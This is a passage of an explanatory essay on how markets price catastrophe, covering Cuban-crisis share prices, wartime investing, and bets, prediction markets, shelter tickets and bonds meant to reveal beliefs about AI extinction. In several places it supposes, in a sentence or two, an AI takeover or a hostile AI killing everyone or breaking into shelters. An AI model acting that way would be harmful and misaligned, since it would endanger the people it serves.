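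Burdekin and Siklos also tested for an effect over the whole crisis, which they date from 16 to 28 October. In ordinary regressions, they found no significant effect in any of the three countries. In a model that lets the size of price swings vary over time, the S&P 500 returned 0.38 percentage points less per day than usual. But Kennedy did not reveal the missiles to the public until the evening of 22 October, after five of the nine trading days had passed.

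Their main finding is that uncertainty made the market's worst days worse. They measure uncertainty by the kurtosis of US returns over three days, a statistic meant to be high when a few values lie far from the rest. On the worst 1% of days, a one-unit increase in this measure goes with returns 1.1 to 1.3 points lower in all three countries. On the worst 10% of days, the difference is only 0.3 to 0.4 points.

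This finding is doubtful because it relies on the kurtosis of three numbers, and the usual formula gives exactly 1.5 for any three numbers that are not all equal. Returns of 0%, 0% and 3% give 1.5, and so do returns of 1%, 2% and 6%. Burdekin and Siklos do not describe using a different formula. If they used the usual one, their measure cannot have risen during the crisis, and their result would mean only that the market's worst days were bad.

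### Fitting prices to opinion polls

Finer also checked whether a 2.63% fall fits what Americans told pollsters about nuclear war. He used three steps to estimate how likely investors thought such a war was.

1. He used Gallup polls from 1953 to 1965 to find how many college graduates thought a world war was likely within five years. (Graduates were more likely than other people to own shares.) He multiplied this by 65%, the share of graduates who thought that such a war would involve nuclear weapons. On this estimate, about 9% considered a nuclear war likely in calm periods and 19% in tense ones.
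2. He assumed that "likely" meant a chance of at least 50%, and that a third of people saw no chance at all. He then fitted a curve to the rest. The typical graduate saw a 15% chance of nuclear war within five years in calm periods and a 25% chance in tense ones.
3. He counted seven crises over twelve years that included at least a subtle nuclear threat, and he assumed that nuclear war could begin only during such a crisis. To produce the 15% and the 25%, each crisis must have about a 9% chance of ending in nuclear war.

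The 9% is an average for all seven crises, not an estimate for Cuba, which newspapers at the time considered more serious than earlier crises.

In Finer's model, the chance of nuclear war within five years rises only from 25% to about 31% when a crisis begins, because investors already expected crises. The earlier change from a calm period to a tense one lowers share prices by about 4.6%, considerably more than the start of a crisis does.

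To turn these beliefs into prices, Finer adapted a rare-disaster model by Gabaix. In it, γ measures only how much people dislike risk. A separate number measures how willing they are to postpone consumption, and Finer sets it so that greater danger lowers share prices. Finer assumes that each person has an even chance of surviving a nuclear war and may care about her heirs, so money paid after her death can still have some value to her. Finer then searched for the values that best match the fall in share prices, the tiny change in the bill yield, and the usual levels of share prices and interest rates.

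| Fall in survivors' consumption | γ that fits | Worth of an extra dollar to survivors at that γ | The same if γ were 4 | Value of a dollar paid after the owner's death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 4 times | 16 times | 100% of its usual value |
| 75% | 1.62 | 9 times | 256 times | 35% |
| 90% | 1.41 | 26 times | 10,000 times | 8% |

The γ that fits is lower than the 3 or 4 that Barro and others needed to explain the usual gap between the returns on shares and safe debt. With a γ of 4, the people in Finer's model would dread a nuclear war so much more that share prices would fall by more than 2.63%. If the war is assumed to be more destructive, γ has to be lower to keep the fall that small. Finer thinks even these values are probably too high, because investors may have put the chance of war over Cuba above 9%.

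The 50% row also holds only if people value money paid after their deaths as much as money they can spend. Some parents might, but that is a lot to assume of the typical investor.

### Why prices fell so little

Finer's result has several possible explanations. Investors may have thought that war was unlikely. The Market Monetarist's *The Cuban missile crisis never happened*, a 2014 blog post, suggests they understood that neither government would start a nuclear war because neither could win one. The post adds that the market was right, since no war came, but a crisis with a 9% chance of nuclear war would also end peacefully 91% of the time. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later said that it was "luck that prevented nuclear war."

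The post says the S&P 500 "flatlined" during the crisis, which omits the fall on 23 October. It correctly says that shares had already dropped more than 20% earlier in the year, so investors may have already priced in the danger. Burdekin and Siklos also consider this possible, because stories about Soviet weapons in Cuba had leaked to the press. However, the worst falls came in May and June, before the US State Department's press briefing on the military build-up in late August. The post blames tighter monetary policy for the slump.

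The polls are evidence against the idea that investors saw almost no danger. In tense periods, about a third of college graduates and people with high incomes expected a world war within five years. But the people whose trades set prices may have been calmer than the typical graduate. Burdekin and Siklos cite polls suggesting that the public saw little danger of war, but the figure they give is from February 1963, three months after the Cuban missile crisis ended.

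Investors may instead have believed in the danger and underreacted to it. Finer reports that the historian Niall Ferguson (2008) thought investors either could not imagine what a nuclear war would do to the economy or saw no point in acting on the risk. The gap between big-city companies and others is evidence against this, at least for some traders. Finer adds that professional fund managers had little reason to protect their clients against a nuclear war, because doing so would have lowered returns if peace held.

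Investors may also have ignored every future in which they would be dead. In a 1963 Gallup poll, most Americans put their own chance of surviving a nuclear war at 50% or less. But in another survey that year, a majority believed the country could recover, including most people in the groups more likely to own shares. Government planners were also fairly hopeful. In a 1958 exercise, they predicted that output per worker might be back to half its pre-war level within a year.

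Investors who thought they might survive a nuclear war still had to plan for one, even if they ignored the futures in which they died. An investor who sees a 9% chance of war and an even chance of surviving it has a 4.5% chance of living through a war and a 91% chance of peace. If she considers only the futures in which she is alive, she should still plan for a 4.7% chance of war (4.5 ÷ 95.5). That is about half the original probability, but it still gives her a reason to sell shares in New York companies.

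Americans who thought nuclear war more likely tended to save less, which also suggests that some people did consider their own deaths. The simplest explanation for the flat bill yields is that investors thought war was unlikely, but big-city shares fell, so investors probably saw some chance of it. A mix of calm and worried investors would fit both the yields and the share prices.

### Korea, Berlin and the approach of the Second World War

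Time magazine called the market reaction to the Cuban crisis the biggest to any international political event since the Korean War. On the first trading day after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, US shares fell about 5%, roughly twice as much as on 23 October 1962. Investors in 1950 were reacting to a war that had already begun and would probably bring higher taxes and price controls, so they had good reasons to sell even if they did not expect anyone to use a nuclear weapon.

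US shares reacted much less visibly to the Berlin crisis of 1961. In August, East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall, and in October US and Soviet tanks faced each other across a checkpoint. Burdekin and Siklos list the 18 largest daily falls in US shares between 1960 and 1965, all of 1.56% or more, and none happened during the crisis. But the crisis lasted for months, so investors may have adjusted prices gradually, which a list of single days would not show.

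Investors in the late 1930s faced a danger closer to an AI takeover that voids property, because shareholders in a conquered country might survive but lose what they owned. *Financial Markets Facing Apocalypse in World War II* (Białkowski and Ronn, 2017) examines share and bond prices in Poland, France, Britain and Sweden, together with journals from the time. According to Finer, Białkowski and Ronn argue that investors in Poland and France underreacted at first but eventually seem to have learned. Burdekin and Siklos report that the main share indexes in Poland and France had fallen by less than 25% from their earlier peaks.

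If a German conquest would make a share worthless and nothing else changed, a 25% fall would mean that investors had come to see a 25% chance of conquest. That estimate was far too optimistic for Polish shareholders. Global Financial Data's *The Nazis and the Stock Markets* notes that the Warsaw exchange closed after the German invasion. After the war, a communist government nationalized most large companies. French investors made a smaller mistake, since many French companies survived the occupation.

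Government bond prices in neutral Switzerland give a clearer record because the market there stayed open. *History as reflected in capital markets* (2000) examines the Swiss prices of five European governments' bonds from 1928 to 1948. Prices clearly reflected the outbreak of the war and countries losing or regaining independence, but not Germany's surrender in 1945. As with the Tsarist bonds in Paris, investors in a safe country could keep trading the bonds of a country in ruins.

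Finer points out that European investors had recently lived through another world war, whereas nobody in 1962 had seen a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. If investors learn about disasters from experience, as the Polish and French evidence suggests, they should price nuclear war less accurately than conquest.

### Investment advice during the war in Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and three days later President Putin put its nuclear forces on high alert. On 4 March, Peter Berezin, chief strategist of the Canadian investment advisory firm BCA Research, published a note titled "Rising Risk of a Nuclear Apocalypse". The Week's *Threats of nuclear war are the last thing the economy needed* quotes the note's estimate of a 10% chance of a "civilization-ending global nuclear war" within 12 months, and its advice to stay "bullish on stocks" over the same period.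 Berezin told eFinancialCareers (*Ex-Goldman Sachs economist*, 2022), however, that he did not expect shares to rise if a nuclear war broke out.

Willem Buiter (2022), a former chief economist of Citigroup, explains Berezin's reasoning. Shares might fall to zero in a nuclear war, but so would every other asset. Since nobody can insure against such a loss, investors should own assets that will gain value if the war does not happen.

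This is sound advice about what to own, because a danger that would wipe out every asset reduces the value of shares and bonds by the same fraction. It is less sound as advice about how much to invest. According to *Why investors should stop worrying (and learn to love the bomb)*, the note told investors to "largely ignore existential risk". But someone who believes there is a 10% chance that her savings will be worthless in a year has a good reason to spend more of them now. One-year US government debt yielded only about 1% that week. If its buyers had shared Berezin's estimate and expected to get nothing after a war, they would have demanded a yield of about 12%.

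A civilization-ending war might leave many people alive, and they would value food, tools or land far from any target. Some assets would therefore keep their value for them, but these would not be on a stock exchange.

Buiter accepts that nobody can insure against an apocalypse, but he doubts that the risk is a reason to buy shares. In *Pricing existential risk* (2022), a column reprinted in the Oman Observer, he argues that investors in denial about the danger could suddenly recognize it. Share prices might then fall without a war, and anyone who had bet against shares could collect. Validea's *The Case For Buying Stocks Amidst Worries About War* reports that Berezin also predicted a market panic, within about a month, and saw it as a chance to buy.

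Share prices swung widely that month, but nuclear fear was only one of many possible causes. According to Euromoney's *Markets can’t price this level of geopolitical risk*, an index of leading US technology companies was down 28% for the year on 14 March but only 12.7% on 22 March. Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs told reporters that the most expensive shares had begun to fall before the invasion. MoneyWeek's *Pricing Armageddon* adds that governments had never imposed such heavy sanctions on such a large producer of raw materials.

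A year after Berezin's note, the S&P 500 was 6% to 7% lower, mainly because inflation had led central banks to raise interest rates. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon, which was the most likely outcome even by his estimate.

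## Bets and securities designed to reveal the chance of catastrophe

Berezin advised investors to disregard a nuclear apocalypse because no asset would protect them from it. By contrast, the economist Tyler Cowen of George Mason University thinks that people who fear an AI disaster should bet on it, and that their failure to do so shows how little they believe in it.

### Why worried people do not short the market

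To short a share is to borrow it and sell it, hoping to buy it back for less. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen (2026) quotes the journalist Tom Chivers's reply to his challenge. Chivers's median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also sees a smaller chance that AI kills everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless.

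Cowen answers that Chivers could keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only if prices fall very far. Cowen thinks many bad scenarios, perhaps most, include a period of great alarm in which the owner could cash in the options before everyone dies. He doesn't think buying AI shares tests anyone's fears, because shares can earn a normal return even if the buyer's reasons were wrong.

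Puts avoid one practical problem with shorting. Someone who shorts $10,000 of shares leaves a deposit with her broker, who demands more money if the shares rise (a margin call). If AI made the shares triple before it hurt anyone, she would owe shares worth $30,000 and might run out of money long before the crash. Mint's *Skeptical investors are hunting for ways to short the AI frenzy* describes how the hedge fund manager Mark Spiegel closed a bet against Nvidia at a small loss, though he was betting that AI companies would cut their spending, not that AI would take over. The buyer of a put can lose only what she paid for it, and if she buys a new one every year, she doesn't have to guess the year of the disaster.

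Whether the puts are worth buying depends on how likely extinction is to come with a warning. Suppose a one-year put pays $50 for every dollar spent if share prices halve, and there is a 1% chance each year that they halve for ordinary reasons. Without any danger from AI, the put returns an average of 50 cents per dollar spent. The table adds the danger from AI and counts only crashes that happen while banks and exchanges still work.

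| Chance of extinction within ten years | No warning crash | Half of extinctions begin with a crash | All begin with a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.50 | $0.76 | $1.02 |
| 50% | $0.50 | $2.17 | $3.85 |

Cowen's challenge is therefore strong against somebody who sees a 50% chance of a slow catastrophe. Somebody who sees a 10% chance would barely break even on the put, even if there were always a warning before extinction. She might still buy it as insurance, since it pays when the rest of her savings have halved, and it would also pay if investors panicked about AI and nothing terrible followed. But money is worth much less to her if she has only a few months to spend it.

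*Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?*, a 2025 repost of an analysis by the blog Model Thinking, finds that fear of doom should not change how people divide their savings between shares and bonds.

 In the simplest version of Model Thinking's analysis, with only one kind of share,

best fraction of savings in shares = (expected return on shares − safe return) ÷ (γ × variance of share returns)

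If shares return five points more than bonds and their standard deviation is 18%, an investor with a risk aversion γ of 2 should hold 77% of her savings in shares. The hazard rate h does not change this share, only how much she spends. If γ is 1, she should spend a fraction δ + h of her savings each year, so with a time preference δ of 1%, a 2% hazard raises her spending from 1% to 3%. The effect is smaller when γ is higher. The model assumes that shares behave the same way until the end, which Cowen disputes.

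Many people who worry about AI have bet on it instead. Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the investment advice he has received from people concerned about AI safety is mostly optimistic, such as buying Nvidia shares or options that pay if the whole market soars. They expect AI to transform the economy and see some chance that it then kills everyone. Only the first belief matters much for choosing investments, so their trades look like those of people who think AI is safe.

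Markets do offer bets on milder harms. According to Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, fear of AI-enabled hacking helped lift shares of the security company CrowdStrike, which more than doubled in six months. A pessimist could also buy default insurance on the debt of regional banks, which may be easier targets for hackers. These trades pay if AI causes a wave of fraud, but investors could not tell from their prices whether extinction would follow.

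### A bet in which the doubter pays first

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan bet Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who fears that AI will kill everyone, that AI would not end the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, because Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings after the world ended. If AI has not ended the world by that date, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

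Caplan (2017) published the full terms, which define the end of the world narrowly. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so he would win even after an AI takeover that left survivors there. He also wins if somebody in control of an AI system deliberately uses it to end the world, although he would be unlikely to collect. If either man dies, his heirs take his place, but Yudkowsky's main heir owes the money only if she inherits more than $200 from him.

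If neither side minded waiting, $100 now would be worth the same as a 50% chance of $200 later. Caplan would gain if he put the chance of doom below 50%, and Yudkowsky would gain if he put it above 50%. Most people want some return for waiting. If i is the yearly return they would want in a world that was sure to survive, then over the 13 years of the bet

break-even chance of doom = 1 − (1 + i)^13 ÷ 2

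| Return wanted for waiting, after inflation | Break-even chance of doom by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Caplan also has to consider whether Yudkowsky will pay. If Caplan wants a 2% annual return for waiting and sees a one in five chance that Yudkowsky won't pay even if the world survives, he expects to gain only if he puts the chance of doom below 19%.

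The table overstates what the bet reveals, because both men could have used a bank instead. The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the end of the world either. If Yudkowsky had borrowed $100 at 4% after inflation, he would owe $167 in 2030 instead of $200, and nothing if everybody was dead. So however likely he thinks doom is, the bet is better for him than a loan only if a bank would charge more than 5.5% after inflation. The bet is better for Caplan than saving only if he could not have earned 5.5% elsewhere, and he calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below that figure. Two people with identical views on AI could take opposite sides of the bet if one borrows at 8% and the other saves at 2%.

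Yudkowsky made the bet partly because he wanted Caplan to bet on the world's survival. Caplan kept winning his bets, while Yudkowsky had lost two large ones in 2016. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part."

*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second bet on the same terms. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at a real interest rate of at least 19% a year. If he discounts the future at 2% a year, he gains only if he thinks the chance of doom is above about 46%. Even then, he would do better with a loan at any real rate below 19%.

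Colbourn had already made a larger bet of this kind in 2024, when his opponent gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. Colbourn wanted the donation to reduce the danger and the bet to show that he was serious. People with such motives will accept financially bad terms, so the terms are a poor measure of what they believe.

Larger bets run into a problem with collateral. Someone lending $250,000 to a person who expects to be dead in four years will want a guarantee, such as money in a locked account. But the pessimist benefits only by spending money before the catastrophe, and he cannot spend what he has locked away.

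Another of Caplan's bets avoids this problem by covering outcomes that people survive. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan explains that Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but isn't sure whether for better or worse. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if such a change happens by the end of 2044, with Caplan as the judge. The bet is about whether AI will be transformative, so a win for Karnofsky would not show whether AI was dangerous.

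### Why prediction markets on extinction lean towards "no"

A prediction market on extinction sells a "yes" contract, which pays a dollar if humanity is extinct by a certain date, and a "no" contract, which pays a dollar if it is not. A buyer of "no" collects as long as she is alive, so the contract is worth as much to her as a safe bond. "Yes" pays only after extinction, when nobody is left to collect, so its price would be zero if everybody traded only for the final payment.

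Actual prices are higher because buyers of "no" have to wait. Suppose the market closes in 14 years and savers can earn 4% a year elsewhere. A "no" contract at 58 cents also returns 4% a year, so nobody trying to make money would pay more for one. "Yes" could therefore cost up to 42 cents before traders had a reason to push the price down. *The curve of AI death* makes both points about the extinction markets on Manifold, a play-money betting website, and compares their prices to opinion polls. If a website paid interest on money tied up in bets, traders would no longer lose money by waiting, and the price of "yes" would fall towards zero.

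### Tickets to a shelter

Hanson's proposal replaces the cash payment with a place in a shelter, which people would want in a disaster. The shelter sells tickets in advance, each of which admits its holder if the disaster comes during a particular year, and people can trade them.

A buyer who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying should pay the same for a one-year ticket to a shelter if she thinks it has a one in 10,000 chance of saving her life. Someone richer might pay $10,000 for the same chance, so an observer cannot infer the danger from a single price. But if next year's tickets cost three times as much as this year's, buyers probably think the danger will be about three times as great, provided the shelter and its customers have not changed.

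The price of a shelter ticket reflects only dangers from which the shelter would protect people. Tickets would be cheap if buyers feared nothing, but also if they feared a hostile AI system that could find and open any shelter. The owner could also sell too many tickets, or let his friends in and lock ticket holders out.

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* accepts that shelter tickets can get around the problem of collecting on a bet, but argues that they do little to correct people who underrate the danger. Such people suffer for their mistake only if the disaster happens, the shelter honours its tickets and the people outside fare worse.

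### Contracts on warning signs

The same post suggests betting on near misses instead, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers, or an accident in a biotechnology laboratory. Buyer and seller both survive these events, so they can settle the bet as usual. The events also happen repeatedly, so people who are too optimistic lose money as often as people who are too pessimistic.

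*The curve of AI death* uses a series of markets on AI disasters of different sizes. In wars and plagues, the number of events tends to fall steadily as the death toll rises, a pattern statisticians call a power law. If AI disasters follow one too, prices in the markets on small disasters can be used to estimate the chance of the largest ones.

Suppose traders see a 30% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 100 people by some date, and a 10% chance of one that kills at least 10,000. A hundredfold increase in deaths then cuts the chance to a third. Extending that pattern to eight billion deaths gives a chance of about 0.4%. If the second market were at 6% instead, the estimate would be about 0.05%. Changing one market's estimate by four percentage points changes the result more than sevenfold, much as Hanson's estimates of large capital losses depended on a single exponent.

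The pattern may also not hold. Some people who fear AI expect few deaths until a system is powerful enough to kill everyone. According to the post, they probably don't have enough evidence to assume this, but markets on small disasters cannot show whether they are right.

Traders also need to agree on what counts as an AI disaster. A reader of the post asked about a laboratory that uses AI to design a pathogen, which escapes and kills over ten million people. The market's creator had not decided whether this would count, and said it would depend partly on how much human error was to blame and how much the AI had added to the pathogen's deadliness. Anyone who stands to win or lose on such a judgement has a reason to influence it.

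A contract on a moratorium is easier to settle. It could pay a dollar if the US government bans the training of more powerful AI systems by 2030. To get from its price to the danger, a trader has to know how likely a moratorium would be if AI were on course to kill everyone and how likely it would be if AI were safe:

chance of danger = (price − chance of a moratorium if AI is safe) ÷ (chance if AI is dangerous − chance if AI is safe)

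Suppose a contract that pays $1 if there is an AI moratorium trades at 20 cents, and a moratorium has a 60% chance of happening if AI is dangerous. If a moratorium has a 10% chance when AI is safe, the price implies a 20% chance that AI is dangerous. If that 10% is raised to 15%, the implied chance of danger falls to 11%, and at 20% it falls to zero.

Political news can move the price without changing the danger. A contract like this would probably have risen in September 2026, when Amodei and Altman backed a slowdown, even if traders had not changed their minds about extinction. A moratorium might also prevent the catastrophe, so a rising price could reflect a lower chance of catastrophe. Officials who help decide on a moratorium could also profit by trading before they announce it.

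### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Insurers have sold catastrophe bonds since the 1990s. Investors put money into a separate account, usually for three to five years, and receive more interest than safe bonds pay. If an agreed event happens, such as a hurricane above a certain strength, the insurer uses the money to pay claims and the investors lose it. Otherwise the investors get it back.

An AI company could issue similar bonds to compensate the victims of an AI accident. Since the money would already be in the account, the victims would not depend on a seller like AIG staying in business. The bonds could also fill a gap in insurance. Hindustan Times reports that a company that writes standard insurance contracts has released a template that excludes many claims for damage caused by generative AI.

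Suppose a one-year AI bond pays 7% and a safe bond pays 4%. If investors want no extra reward for taking risks, and would lose everything in an accident, the two bonds are equally attractive when 1.07 × (1 − p) = 1.04, where p is the chance of the accident, so p = 2.8%. If investors do want a reward for risk, the estimate is lower.

The gap between the two bonds does not reflect the chance of extinction, and neither does any other comparison of two payments due on the same date. The gap measures only the chance of an accident after which somebody can still pay the victims.

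The company chooses which accidents its bond covers, so it could pick ones that are unlikely or hard to prove. Investors could demand more interest for a badly written bond, but few know enough about AI to judge, and they might rely on auditors whom the company pays. Even a bond with clear rules can pay out too late. The World Bank's pandemic bonds depended on measures such as the size and spread of an outbreak, and they paid out only in April 2020, when Covid-19 had already reached most of the world. A company that has passed its losses to investors may also take less care, unless it expects to pay more for its next bond.

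### Paying forecasters before anyone knows the answer

Other methods pay forecasters without waiting for the event. In reciprocal scoring, a sponsor asks two separate groups for the chance of extinction by 2100. Each forecaster also predicts the other group's median answer, and the sponsor pays those whose predictions are closest. A forecaster who thinks the other group is careful and well informed will do best by predicting that its median matches her own honest estimate.

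Rewarding forecasters for predicting another group's forecast works badly when one of them knows more than the others. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to believe the risk is 30%, but expects the other group to say 4% because it hasn't heard those reasons. She earns most by predicting 4%, and the sponsor never learns her reasons unless he also asks for them. If both groups hold the same mistaken belief, the method rewards them for it. Forecasters who could talk to each other might also agree on an answer in advance.

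A self-resolving prediction market settles bets using later trades instead of the event's outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see the current estimate and change it if they wish. After each trade, the market has, say, a 10% chance of closing. The sponsor then pays each trader according to how much closer she moved the estimate to the final one.

For example, suppose a trader raises the estimate from 5% to 8% and the market closes at 9%. Her trade reduced the squared error from (9 − 5)², or 16, to (9 − 8)², or 1, so she earns 15 points. If the market had closed at 4%, she would have lost 15 points. She does best by reporting what she believes if she expects later traders to have better evidence and to report it honestly. The last trader's estimate can't be scored against a later one, so the sponsor has to pay her a fixed fee.

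Traders may follow a rumour or a round number because they expect others to follow it, like the traders in Froot and colleagues' model who study a worthless number. Every trader would make money while the estimate drifted away from the truth, and no later event would expose the mistake.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it measures | Who must be alive, and when | How people can game it |
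|---|---|---|---|
| Put options on shares | The chance of a crash from any cause while contracts still pay | Buyer and seller, with time left to spend the money | Little scope in a large market |
| Bet in which the doubter pays first | Mostly the interest rate the two sides will accept | The pessimist now, and both sides on the repayment date | The pessimist refuses to repay, or bets for publicity |
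| Prediction market on extinction | Opinion, with a lean towards "no" | Buyers of "no" at the end; buyers of "yes" never collect | Enthusiasts can move the price cheaply |
| Shelter tickets | Dangers that the shelter would protect against | Ticket holders during the disaster | The owner sells too many tickets or shuts people out |
| Contracts on warning signs | The chance of a smaller disaster or a new law | Both sides on the settlement date | Traders dispute definitions, or officials trade on their own decisions |
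| AI catastrophe bonds | The chance of an accident that leaves survivors | Victims after an accident, or investors when the bond ends | The company writes narrow terms |
| Reciprocal scoring | What forecasters expect other forecasters to say | Forecasters and sponsor until payday | Forecasters agree on an answer |
| Self-resolving market | Where traders expect the estimate to end up | Traders and sponsor until the market closes | Traders follow a rumour together |
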